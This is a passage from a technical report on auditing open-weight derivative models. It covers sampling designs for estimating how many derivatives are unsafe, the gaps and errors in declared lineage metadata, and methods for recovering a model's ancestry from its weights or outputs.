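| Proportional to downloads | ± 4.3 points | ± 22.2 points |
| Uniform | No usable estimate | ± 5.6 points |
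| 100 in each stratum | ± 2.5 points | ± 8.9 points |

Stratifying gives a better estimate of the download-weighted share than drawing in proportion to downloads, because the auditor tests every head model and the group with most of the downloads therefore contributes no sampling error. Moving 50 tests from the middle to the tail would change the margins to 3.4 and 7.3 points, which might suit an auditor who cares more about the model-weighted share. Stratifying also gives a separate figure for each group, so the auditor would see that tail models are unsafe about five times as often as head models.

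Survey statisticians prefer this design for similar reasons. A textbook chapter, also called *Unequal probability sampling*, treats unequal chances of selection as a major problem for surveys with several purposes. It recommends stratification, but overstates the case by claiming that it always improves accuracy, whatever the variable. On the invented hub, 100 tests per stratum give a less precise estimate of the model-weighted share than 300 uniform draws. Stratification reliably helps when each stratum gets tests in proportion to its number of models, but here that would narrow the margin by only about a tenth of a point.

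An auditor could stratify by model family, upload date or kind of derivative instead of popularity. Longpre and colleagues attribute 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning and 4% to quantized copies, so a sample in proportion to downloads would contain about five fine-tunes for each quantized copy. In Rahman and colleagues' inventory, the two kinds were nearly equal in number, so a uniform sample would contain similar numbers of each. The contrast is only rough because the two studies classified models differently. An auditor who wants to compare the kinds can set a quota for each, provided that the hub's records show which kind a model is. Models without that information need their own stratum, because leaving them out would shrink the sampling frame.

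### Hand-picking

Researchers can also choose models by judgement rather than at random. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a patch intended to make fine-tuned models safer, documents this approach well. The researchers first ranked text-generation models of one to two billion weights, released since September 2024, by how many derivatives each had in January 2026. Four base models stood out for their number of fine-tunes, and a search for fine-tunes and adapters of these four returned 2,688 distinct derivatives. The researchers then filtered the model cards for words connected with fine-tuning and safety, and later restricted the evaluation to the Llama and Qwen lineages. The main study covers 14 models, some of them reference versions from the original developers.

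That is a reasonable way to find out whether a patch works on a particular kind of model, but the 14 can't support an estimate for all 2,688. Nobody knows each derivative's chance of being chosen, *pᵢ*, so the results can't be weighted by dividing by it. The keyword filter excluded every derivative without a model card. It may also have skewed the selection in an unknown direction, since a maker who mentions refusals on a card may have tried to preserve or weaken them.

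Hand-picking works best for showing that something exists. One unsafe derivative of a well-known model is enough to show that such derivatives can be made. But an auditor who picked 14 suspicious-looking models from the invented hub could easily find all 14 unsafe, whether the model-weighted share was 47% or 4%.

### Why relatives are not independent evidence

The margins above assume that the auditor draws each model independently from the whole frame. They still hold if the draw happens to include several relatives, but not if the auditor first picks a few families and then tests many members of each. That shortcut is tempting because relatives often need the same base model and conversation format, so setting up one makes the others easier to set up.

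Derivatives of the same model inherit its weights, so if one answers most harmful requests, the others are more likely to do so too. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients from the same practice. Littenberg and MacLean (2006) explain in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* that the more alike the patients within a practice are, the closer the effective sample size comes to the number of practices. If all of a practice's patients were identical, measuring a second one would add no information.

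The design effect expresses this as a number. If the auditor tests *m* models in each family, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the intra-cluster correlation, the fraction of all the variation between models that is due to differences between families. It is 0 if relatives are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests they are worth.

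Suppose an auditor picks 15 families at random, tests 20 models in each, and *r* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 300 tests give about as much precision as 45 independent tests. For a share near 47%, the margin of error is about 15 points, compared with about 6 for 300 independent tests. Testing two models in each of 150 families would lower the design effect to 1.3, and the 300 tests would then be equivalent to about 231 independent ones.

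Families differ greatly in size, and an auditor may test more members of some than of others. For unequal clusters, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests setting *m* to the average size if the sizes vary little, or to the largest size to be cautious.

The value of *r* is harder to settle. According to the same article, most correlations are between 0 and 0.20. Littenberg and MacLean calculated 112 correlations from 73 medical practices and found a median of 0.0185. The highest was 0.288, for whether patients got a routine kidney test on time, which presumably depends a good deal on the practice. A value of 0.3 is high by these standards, but people who share a doctor have much less in common than models that share most of their weights.

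### When the sample contains no unsafe model

An auditor may test 300 models and find none unsafe even if the hub contains some. If half a percent of the hub's models were unsafe, 300 independent uniform draws would still miss them all about 22% of the time.

When a sample contains no unsafe models, the rule of three gives the largest share of unsafe models that is still plausible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, with *n* above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. If a fraction *p* of models is unsafe, the chance that *n* independent draws are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm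 of 0.05 is close to −3.

The limit for 300 uniform draws is 1%, so a hub of 100,000 derivatives could still contain 1,000 unsafe ones. If the auditor drew in proportion to downloads, the 1% applies to downloads rather than models. Only about 30 of those draws would come from a tail like the invented hub's, so the limit there is about 10%, or 9,000 models. If the 300 tests came from 15 families and gave only as much information as 45 independent tests, the limit would be nearly 7%. The rule depends on random draws, so it gives no limit for hand-picked models.

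The limit also depends on how reliably the test detects unsafe models. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an auditor's harmful requests expose only four in five unsafe models, the limit for 300 uniform draws rises from 1% to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

### Sampling recipes instead of models

An auditor can also find out how people usually make derivatives and then make some under controlled conditions. This amounts to sampling recipes, which are combinations of base model, training method and data. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) did this for adapters in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* to find out whether training on harmless data changes a model's safety.

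They retrieved the metadata of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, of which 833,149 had valid records. Among these, 50,465 had both the tag for adapter methods and the configuration file that an adapter needs to run. They retrieved 49,982 of these files and counted the most common methods, base models and datasets.

| Method | How it changes the model | Adapters on the hub | Share of the study's trained models |
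|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Adds small matrices to the model's layers | 48,007 | 25% |
| Prompt-Tuning | Puts learned numbers in front of the user's input | 640 | 25% |
| Prefix Tuning | Feeds learned numbers into the model's layers | 608 | None |
| P-Tuning | A more elaborate form of Prompt-Tuning | 448 | 25% |
| IA³ | Rescales signals inside the layers | 100 | 25% |

They left out Prefix Tuning because their software did not support it for some of the models. The most common base families were Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-2, and they took one model with seven to eight billion weights from each family except GPT-2. Of the five most common datasets, they used the two that consist of conversations. The other three are for tasks such as sorting news articles by topic.

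Taraghi and colleagues then trained 264 models, covering up to six training settings for each pairing of method and base, with three repeats of each. They removed 10 models that failed to run properly and 19 that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, which left 235. They gave each remaining model 330 harmful prompts, and its safety score is the percentage of answers that another model, LLaMA-Guard 2, classified as safe. They used a further 96 models, trained on programming exercises, to check whether the results were specific to conversational data.

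The main advantage of a controlled experiment is that auditors can compare each result with the right starting point and change one ingredient at a time. Taraghi and colleagues could do this because they knew every model's base, data and settings. Sampling uploaded models rarely allows it, because a difference between two strangers' fine-tunes could be due to the data, the method, the base or an undocumented step. In their experiment, the method and the base affected safety much more than the number of training rounds or the choice between the two conversational datasets. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or slightly improve safety, whereas Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning tended to reduce it. Gemma was the only base whose average score fell by a statistically significant amount.

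The drawback is that the experiment's averages do not describe the hub. Across all 235 models, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, but the experiment's mix of methods differs from the hub's. LoRA accounts for 96% of adapters on the hub and a quarter of those in the experiment, while the two methods with the worst results account for about 2% of adapters on the hub and half of those in the experiment. Reweighting the results by how common each method is on the hub would help, but only for recipes that the team tried.

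The experiment left out many recipes. Its two conversational datasets were among the most common that uploaders named, yet together they appear in only 381 of the 49,982 adapters, less than 1%. Uploaders often name no dataset, and some use private data. Taraghi and colleagues also counted methods, bases and datasets separately, so a combination of a common method, base and dataset could still be rare. The experiment used cleaned, harmless data, so its results don't show what happens when people weaken refusals on purpose. It also didn't cover merges, quantized copies or long chains of fine-tunes. Another difference is that 29 models were discarded from the experiment, while nobody removes a derivative from the hub for being incoherent. The paper acknowledges that if these failures were linked to unsafe behaviour, its worst cases may look milder than they should.

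The experiment can still help plan a sample of real derivatives, because it gives a rough idea of how alike models in the same family are. Before any training, the safety scores of the four base models were 93.9 for Llama, 92.1 for Gemma, 83.9 for Qwen and 55.2 for Mistral, a standard deviation of about 18 points. The standard deviation of the changes after training ranged from 5.8 points within the Qwen family to 14.8 within the Mistral family. Putting these figures into the definition of *r* gives a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.9.

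This is a crude calculation from four families, one of which apparently had no dedicated safety training. Uploaders also use more varied recipes than Taraghi and colleagues did, so real relatives are probably less alike. But if *r* were 0.6, 300 tests spread over 15 families would give only about as much information as 24 independent tests, so an auditor should cover more families and test fewer models in each.

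## What uploaders declare about a model's ancestry

Auditors need to know which family each derivative belongs to if they want to spread tests over many families, and they need to know its parent to measure what the maker changed. The easiest way to find out is to read the declared lineage, which is the ancestry the uploader states in the repository's metadata. But fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face have a declared parent, and some of the declared parents can't be found or are wrong.

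### The records and who fills them in

Four parts of a repository can contain information about ancestry.

| Record | What it shows about ancestry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model field | The parent, or several parents for a merge | The uploader, or the software that made the model |
| Relation type | Whether the model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy | Hugging Face infers it unless the uploader sets it |
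| Text of the model card | Anything the uploader chooses to mention | The uploader, or software with a template |
| config.json | Where the maker's software loaded the starting model from | The software, when it saves the model |

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, uploaders fill in the base-model field with the parent's identifier on the hub, or a list of identifiers for a merge. The hub then shows the parent on the derivative's page and lets users search for every model derived from it. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from the same entries, so a wrong entry puts the model in the wrong tree.

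Uploaders can name a model's parent in a field at the top of the model card file. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* describes the card as optional, so naming a parent is optional too. Researchers have found models with the wrong relation type and models whose named parent no longer exists, so any checks Hugging Face makes on the entries don't catch every error.

A model's config.json file mainly describes its structure, but it usually also records where the starting model came from. If the maker loaded the starting model from the hub, the entry is that model's name, such as microsoft/DialoGPT-small for a model called rockchatbot. If the maker loaded it from a folder on a private machine, the entry is the folder's location, which doesn't help an outsider identify the starting model.

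### How much is missing

Published figures for missing records range from 6.5% to more than 70%, mainly because they describe different records and different groups of models. Several of the figures come from *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), which covers 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot.

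| Record | Share of models without it | Models counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parent | More than 70% | Whole hub, over 1.5 million, 2025 | Horwitz and colleagues |
| Any entry for a starting model | 6.5% | 317,133 language models | Ajibode and colleagues |
| A starting model found in the dataset | About 55% | The same | Ajibode and colleagues |
| Kind of change | 52.7% | The same | Ajibode and colleagues |
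| Licence | 59% | The same | Ajibode and colleagues |
| Model card | More than 50% | Whole hub, over 1.5 million, 2025 | Horwitz and colleagues |
| Model card | 33% | Whole hub, 1.86 million, 2025 | Laufer and colleagues |

The 6.5% looks much better than the 70% because Ajibode and colleagues accepted any text in the relevant entry of config.json or the base-model field, even the path of a temporary folder. When they kept only parents that were also in their dataset, and one parent for each merge, 141,669 models remained, about 45% of the total. They state that parent-child links exist for all models on Hugging Face, but these counts contradict that. The true share with an identifiable parent is probably somewhat higher than 45%, because the filter also rejected recognisable names that matched no entry in the dataset, such as bert-base-uncased (a well-known older language model).

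Even 45% is too high for the hub as a whole. Ajibode and colleagues started with a snapshot of 1,048,575 models, kept the 515,480 that had a task label, and then kept the 319,365 of those whose config.json file they could retrieve. Nearly all of these were language models. Models with a task label averaged 2,168 downloads, compared with 168 for those without one, so the study covers the more popular and better documented part of the hub. It probably also leaves out most adapters, which have their own type of configuration file. Only 2,276 models in the dataset count as adapters or similar, whereas Taraghi and colleagues found about 50,000 adapters on the hub.

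The starting number is suspicious because it matches the 1,048,575 rows an Excel sheet can hold below its header. The list may have been cut off there. The snapshot was supposed to match Horwitz and colleagues' dataset, which had 1.3 million models.

The 52.7% figure is for missing records of how a model was changed, not of its parent. Ajibode and colleagues searched each model's configuration file, tags and name for keywords, such as "lora" for an adapter or "4bit" for a quantized copy, and counted the record as missing if they found none. They would also count the record as missing for a model trained from scratch, though it has no change to report. Conversely, they counted a model with "chat" or "instruct" in its name as a fine-tune, even if the uploader had not said how it was made. The 52.7% is therefore only a rough guide to how many derivatives lack this information.

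The two figures for model cards are harder to reconcile. Horwitz and colleagues report that more than half of 1.5 million models had no card, which implies fewer than 750,000 cards. Laufer and colleagues counted 1,247,149, nearly 500,000 more, on a hub that had grown by only about 360,000 models. Growth alone can't explain the difference, so either the studies counted differently or uploaders added a great many cards to old models. Horwitz and colleagues also give a figure of over 60% elsewhere, citing earlier papers. The count by Laufer and colleagues seems more reliable because they requested every model's card individually, but it includes cards as short as 11 characters.

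Nearly all models in the family trees have a card, while models without relatives often lack one. The base-model field is in the same file as the card, so an uploader who names a parent has created at least part of a card. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people who make derivatives are more careful about documentation.

### What changes between parent and child

Even when an uploader names the right parent, an auditor can't assume that the parent's other metadata applies to the child. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of them. The task label changed in 23% of the pairs they checked for task labels.

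Most licence changes went from stricter terms to looser ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a derivative of such a model has a different licence, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these conditions. Some uploaders may therefore be breaking the original terms. A permissive licence on a derivative is also poor evidence that its parent was permissively licensed.

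Model cards also change in both length and content. Phrases such as "automatically generated" become more common in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges and quantized copies, so Laufer and colleagues suspect that training software writes them. Fine-tunes' cards also tend to list fewer languages than their parents' cards, often only English.

Laufer and colleagues compared whole metadata records by splitting each into terms, giving rarer terms more weight, and scoring each pair of models from 0 to 1 by how closely their terms matched. Related models matched better than random pairs, but siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent) matched each other better than they matched the parent. If each child had copied the parent's record and changed it at random, the opposite would be true, because two siblings would differ by both sets of changes. Uploaders must therefore be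 changing the records in similar ways.

Shared software is a likely reason that sibling models' records look alike. In Ajibode and colleagues' data, the tag "generated_from_trainer" appeared on the child but not its parent in 38,165 cases, and the tag's name suggests that training software added it. Siblings also name the same parent in their tags, which may make their records more similar.

Models with similar metadata can behave differently. Metadata fields such as language, licence, task and software don't measure what a model refuses. Suppose one person fine-tunes a chat model on recipes and another fine-tunes it on examples of complying with harmful requests. Both could upload the result as an English text-generation model with the same licence and tags. Conversely, a quantized copy of the recipe model would have several new tags but would probably behave much like its source.

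On average, child models keep 98.2% of the settings in their parent's config.json, and 31.4% of parent-child pairs list exactly the same settings. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally keeps the same layers and vocabulary, so the file can stay the same whether or not fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals.

### Inferring the kind of change

Configuration files are more useful for working out how somebody made a derivative. A quantized copy, for example, usually has extra settings for the number of bits per weight. Ajibode and colleagues used such clues to build SemFin, a tool that predicts missing metadata from a model's tags and the names of its settings.

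They began with the 150,044 models whose kind of change they had identified from keywords, and gave each model only one label. If a model's name contained both "Distill" (for training a small model to imitate a larger one) and "4bit", for instance, they used the later word and labeled the model quantized. If somebody fine-tuned and quantized a model before uploading it, the label therefore records only one of the two steps.

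They then recorded which settings and tags each model had, but not the settings' values. They removed words that exactly matched an answer, such as "finetune", so that the program could not take the label directly from its input. They trained LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict five kinds of metadata, and tested it on 16,579 models not used in training.

The table compares its accuracy with that of two methods from Horwitz and colleagues, which fill in a missing label by majority vote among a model's siblings or its nearest relatives. The figures for these methods include only models for which the vote produced a label. The sibling vote produced none for 16.6% of the test models, and the nearest-relatives vote produced none for 7.5%.

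| Metadata | SemFin | Vote among siblings | Vote among nearest relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | 83.2% | 68.0% | 56.0% |
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% | 75.3% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Architecture | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Voting works well for the architecture and the software library, which rarely change between parent and child, but badly for the type of modification, because one parent can have both fine-tuned and quantized children. SemFin has its largest advantage in identifying the type of modification.

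The 83.2% is probably too high for the models that need the prediction. The correct answers in the test came from a keyword search, partly of the same files and tags that SemFin reads, so the test measures how well SemFin reproduces that search. Every test model also had all five kinds of metadata, but only 82,892 of the 315,106 eligible models did. The 167,089 models without a known kind of change are those where the search found no keyword. Nobody has checked a sample of them by hand to see how often SemFin is right.

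Ajibode and colleagues nevertheless predicted the kind of change for all 167,089 and counted how many chains of derivatives they could now trace with every step labelled. A chain runs from a model with no parent in the data to one with no children. The number rose from 31,795 to 131,788, an increase of about 314%. The paper's abstract says that traceable chains "expand by 75.9%", but that figure is the share of the final total that the predictions added (99,993 of 131,788). The abstract has the same error for licences, where it gives an expansion "by 53.6%" although the number of chains more than doubled, from 60,965 to 131,356.

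The predictions also changed the apparent mix of derivatives. Fine-tuning-only chains rose from 39% to 57% of the total, while quantization-only chains fell from 29% to 15%. This change matters to an auditor who sets quotas by kind of derivative, but prediction errors make the new mix uncertain. Even at 83.2% accuracy, about 28,000 of the 167,089 labels would be wrong, and a chain with two predicted steps would have both right only about 69% of the time if the errors were independent. Counts for rare categories are especially doubtful. For example, the number of models in chains that involve only pruning, which deletes parts of a model, rose from 91 to 3,493, and misclassified fine-tunes could account for most of that rise.

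SemFin predicts how a model was derived from its parent, but it doesn't identify the parent. The links in the new chains were already in config.json or the base-model field. If the uploader named no parent, SemFin might correctly predict that the model is a fine-tune but could not identify which model it came from. Finding a parent that nobody has named requires comparing the models' weights or outputs.

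### Missing, vague, mistaken and false declarations

The most common problem is a missing declaration. Another page of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* asks people who publish quantized copies to link them to the original through the base-model field, and the company's employees sometimes contact individual uploaders about it. One of them, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked the publisher of a quantized copy to fill in the field, and the publisher promised to do so from then on. Another, davanstrien, in *Add base_model metadata*, proposed the missing entry himself, and the model's owner accepted it. In a third case, nielsr, in *Add metadata and improve model card*, proposed adding the parent along with the licence, software library and task. At least some uploaders apparently leave the field blank because they don't know about it or haven't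 got round to filling it in, rather than to hide anything.

A correct declaration can also break later if the parent model is removed from the hub. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that others named as their source, and 1,612 of them, nearly 5%, had disappeared. Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, broke 3,038 references. An auditor can still tell which family these derivatives belong to but has to find the parent elsewhere before comparing them with it.

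Vague declarations are filled in but don't identify the parent. Ajibode and colleagues describe a quantized copy whose config.json lists its starting point as /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x, a temporary folder on the maker's computer. A person can easily guess the parent because the repository's name includes "bigscience-bloomz-560m", but software that reads only the configuration file can't, and an auditor with 100,000 derivatives can't read every name.

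Mistaken declarations are harder to notice than missing ones because they look complete. While reviewing model cards, Horwitz and colleagues found some models wrongly labeled "quantized" and others missing that label. They recommend checking the number format of the stored weights instead of relying on the label. This check can detect a wrong relation type but not a wrong parent.

An auditor can find some wrong parents by looking for impossible entries. Ajibode and colleagues had a rule to discard cases where a model was listed as its own parent. An auditor can also compare upload dates. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships, which leaves roughly 1,000 exceptions. Some of these entries may still be correct, since a developer can delete a model and upload it again later. Neither check would catch a wrong parent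 that was uploaded before the child and has the same architecture.

A deliberately false declaration looks the same as a mistaken one. An uploader who wants to publish a derivative of a restrictively licensed model under looser terms has a reason to omit the parent or name a different one. Laufer and colleagues' counts of licence changes do not measure how often this happens, because they could compare licences only where the uploader had named the parent. Horwitz and colleagues report the inconsistent labels without attributing them to carelessness or deceit. To show that a declaration was deliberately false, an investigator would need evidence from outside the metadata, such as a match between the model's weights and those of an undeclared parent, and some sign that the uploader knew the real source.

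### How a wrong parent spoils the comparison

Naming the wrong parent most distorts the difference between a derivative's harmful compliance rate and its parent's. Suppose a developer releases a raw model and a safety-trained version. One person fine-tunes the safety-trained version and weakens its refusals. A second person fine-tunes that model on cooking recipes, which hardly affects its refusals, and uploads a derivative that complies with 45% of harmful requests. The table shows what an auditor would conclude from each parent the second person might name.

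| Declared parent | Parent's rate | Difference | Apparent effect of the recipe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person's fine-tune (correct) | 44% | +1 point | Almost none |
| The developer's safe version | 6% | +39 points | It destroyed most of the refusals |
| The developer's raw model | 80% | −35 points | It made the model much safer |

The derivative's own rate is 45% in every row, so a wrong parent usually doesn't affect an estimate of how many derivatives are unsafe, but it does affect any claim about who or what made them unsafe. Uploaders can easily name the developer's safe version by mistake, because it is better known than the fine-tune in between and the two share an architecture and perhaps most of a name.

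A few such errors can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose 100 derivatives come from the safe version and fine-tuning raised their compliance rates by 5 points on average. If ten of the uploaders name the raw model instead, the auditor subtracts the raw model's 80% compliance rate for those ten rather than the safe version's 6%, which lowers the average change by 7.4 points. The auditor would then report that fine-tuning lowered compliance rates by 2.4 points on average.

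When the derivative is an adapter, its own rate can also be wrong. If the uploader named the wrong version of the base model, the adapter may still load but produce answers that ordinary users would not see. A similar problem arises with a full fine-tune if the auditor takes the conversation format from the declared parent.

When uploaders don't declare a model's parent, auditors can't tell which derivatives in a sample are related, so they don't know how far to widen the margin of error. This is a problem even if they never calculate how a derivative differs from its parent.

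Restricting the comparison to derivatives whose parent the auditor can identify avoids some of these errors, but those derivatives are not typical. In Ajibode and colleagues' data, models with an identifiable parent averaged 4,664 downloads, compared with 3,448 for the rest. An auditor can still report compliance rates for the whole sample and differences only for models with confirmed parents, if the report makes clear that the two results cover different groups.

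## Recovering ancestry from weights and behaviour

When an uploader names no parent, or the wrong one, an auditor can look for the actual parent by comparing the model with possible ancestors. The result is recovered lineage, meaning ancestry inferred from a model's weights, configuration files or behaviour rather than read from its metadata. The methods differ in what they can establish about a pair of models.

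Two models are related if one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. An auditor who knows which models are related can sort a sample into families. To draw a family tree, the auditor must also know which of two related models came first. To measure what a model's maker changed, the auditor must also identify the model's direct parent.

| Approach | Are they related? | Which came first? | Which is the direct parent? | What the auditor needs |
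|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree recovery (2024) | Yes | Yes, if the auditor knows what kind of training each model had | Yes | Weights of all the models |
| Atlas charting (2025) | Yes | Yes, from upload dates | Yes, using declared parents for merges | Weights, upload dates and some model cards |
| Independence test (2025) | Yes | No | No | Weights of both models |
| Output comparison (2025) | Yes | No, the auditor chooses the candidate parents | Picks the most similar candidate | Answers from all the models |
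| Provenance set (2026) | Yes | No, the auditor chooses the candidates | No, returns all likely ancestors | Answers from all the models |
| Decision regions (2026) | Yes | No | No | Token probabilities from one model, answers from the other |

### Rebuilding a tree from weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, present a method called MoTHer that rebuilds family trees from weights. Fine-tuning normally changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative stays close to its parent. MoTHer measures the distance between models *u* and *v* as

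*d*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*L*) Σ ‖*uₗ* − *vₗ*‖,

where *L* is the number of layers and ‖*uₗ* − *vₗ*‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two models' weights in layer *l*. In a tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree.

MoTHer uses a different distance for models fine-tuned with LoRA, the most common adapter method. LoRA changes each layer by a matrix of low rank, meaning one whose rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. If one model's LoRA has rank 8 and its sibling's has rank 16, they differ from their parent by matrices of rank at most 8 and 16, but they can differ from each other by a matrix of rank up to 24. The rank of the difference therefore helps to distinguish a model's parent from its siblings.

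Neither distance reveals which model came first, because the distance from *u* to *v* is the same as from *v* to *u*. For direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie very far from the average. For the weights *w* in one layer, with mean *m*, it is

*k* = E[(*w* − *m*)⁴] / (E[(*w* − *m*)²])²,

where E means the average over all the weights. MoTHer adds up *k* over the layers. Horwitz and colleagues found that this total rises during broad initial training and falls during narrow fine-tuning, so a fine-tune should have lower kurtosis than its parent. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but none of these changed as consistently.

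MoTHer can use kurtosis to identify which model is the parent only if the user correctly specifies the kind of training each model had. Continued training on broad data may raise kurtosis, giving the child a higher value than its parent. A user who labels that training as narrow will mistake the child for the parent.

MoTHer then builds the tree in three steps:

1. It sorts the models into families by distance, since unrelated models are usually much further apart than relatives.
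2. Within each family, it gives every possible parent-child link a cost, which is the distance plus a penalty if kurtosis suggests the opposite direction.
3. It chooses the cheapest set of links that gives every model except the root exactly one parent.

In a hypothetical family, model A has a kurtosis of 9, B has 7 and C has 6. A and B are 1 unit apart, as are B and C, and A and C are 2 units apart. The penalty in MoTHer is 0.3 times the average entry in the distance table, or about 0.27 here.

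| Possible tree | Distances | Penalties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the parent of B, and B of C | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B is the parent of both A and C | 2 | 0.27 | 2.27 |
| C is the parent of B, and B of A | 2 | 0.53 | 2.53 |
| A is the parent of both B and C | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

MoTHer would select the top row because the distances rule out a direct link between A and C, and the penalties identify A as the root.

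To test MoTHer, Horwitz and colleagues trained more than 500 models, nearly all of them versions of ViT, an image-recognition architecture. The main test used four collections, each with 105 models from five unrelated families of the same architecture. A link counted as correct only if MoTHer connected the right two models in the right direction.

| How the researchers made the derivatives | Correct links |
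|---|---|
| LoRA with varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA with a single rank | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 94% |
| A mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 90% |

The results table in the MoTHer paper lists 83% accuracy for the mixture of five model families but 90% for each family in it, so the 83% looks like a mistake. MoTHer sorted all the models into the right families, although the researchers had supplied the number of families. Accuracy was lower, at 79%, for a deeper family of 121 models in five generations. Quantizing half the models to 16 or 8 bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers did not report results for 4-bit copies, which lose more detail.

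MoTHer also recovered three of the four links between five versions of Stable Diffusion, whose model cards describe how the versions descend from one another. It wrongly identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

### Duplicates, quantized copies and siblings on a real hub

MoTHer did much worse on larger families from Hugging Face. In the 2025 atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues compared it with a new method on one Qwen, one Llama and one Stable Diffusion family. As a baseline, they assigned every model to the parent with the most children.

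| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas method | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |
| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Parent with the most children | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |

MoTHer did worse than the baseline on the Llama family, partly because a real hub contains kinds of model that were missing from the 2024 collections. An exact duplicate is as close to every other model as the original is, so distance can't show which of the two is the parent. Quantized copies cause nearly the same problem. The atlas method therefore never lets a duplicate or a quantized copy be a parent. The rule is safe for quantized copies because 99.41% of those with documented relationships had no children. Without it, accuracy on the Llama family would have been 36.6%.

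The atlas method infers the direction of descent from upload dates instead of kurtosis, assuming that parents appear on the hub before their children. Dates also help with two patterns where distance is misleading. Some developers upload a series of snapshots from a single training run, so each snapshot is the parent of the next. Others train many versions of one parent with slightly different settings, so the versions are siblings.

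Two models fine-tuned from the same parent can be closer to each other than to the parent. Suppose each fine-tune moves the weights by a distance of 1. If the two changes are unrelated, they will be almost at right angles, because the weights have so many dimensions, and the siblings will be about 1.41 apart. But similar data and settings push the weights in similar directions. Once the angle between the changes is below 60 degrees, the siblings are less than 1 apart, and a method that picks the nearest model as the parent will mistake one sibling for the other's parent.

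The atlas method uses a model's five nearest neighbours to distinguish a series of snapshots from a group of siblings. If the neighbours closest in weights are also closest in upload time, it assumes they are snapshots and links the model to the nearest earlier one. Otherwise it assumes they are siblings and links the model to the oldest neighbour. Ignoring this distinction lowered accuracy on the Stable Diffusion family from 85.1% to 71.7%.

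Removing the rule for duplicates raised accuracy on Stable Diffusion to 88.8%, although the paper says each rule improves accuracy.

The atlas method also takes less compute than MoTHer. It compares about 100 randomly chosen neurons per model instead of all the weights, which hardly affects its accuracy. Once it has the samples, it can chart a family of thousands of models in seconds.

The correct answers used to measure accuracy came mostly from parents that uploaders had declared. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with those declarations in fairly well documented families, and accuracy may be different for models whose uploaders declared nothing. Even in these families, the method got about one parent in five wrong for the language models. Most of the wrong parents are probably close relatives, since the method searches among near neighbours, but a close relative can still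 have quite different refusals.

### Testing whether two models are related

A small distance between two models does not by itself show how likely they are to be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) converts similarity into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close under the null hypothesis that the two models started training from independent random weights.

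The test uses the order of a model's hidden units. A language model has thousands of these in each layer, and each computes one intermediate number from the layer's input. If somebody swaps unit 5 with unit 900 and rearranges their connections to match, the model gives exactly the same answers. Developers start training from random weights, and standard training treats all units alike, so every order is equally likely. A fine-tune keeps its parent's order, whereas two models with separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance.

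The auditor calculates the p-value as follows:

1. Measure how similar models A and B are, comparing units in the same positions.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, measure the similarity again, and repeat this 99 times.
3. Rank the real similarity among the 100 results.

If the models are independent, the real A is one more random order, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 100, which makes the p-value 0.01. This holds whatever data either model was trained on and however the auditor measures similarity, although a poor measure would miss more related models.

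Shuffling is slow, and 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B, calculates the rank correlation between their positions and converts this to a p-value with a standard formula. It does this for each layer and combines the results.

The p-value is valid only if model A's starting weights had no preferred order and its training treated all hidden units alike. Common training algorithms meet the second condition, but one that gave each unit a different learning rate based on its position would not. The other model doesn't have to meet either condition, so developers who use their own model as A can rely on the p-value without trusting the other model's uploader, provided they know how they trained their own. Both models must have the same architecture.

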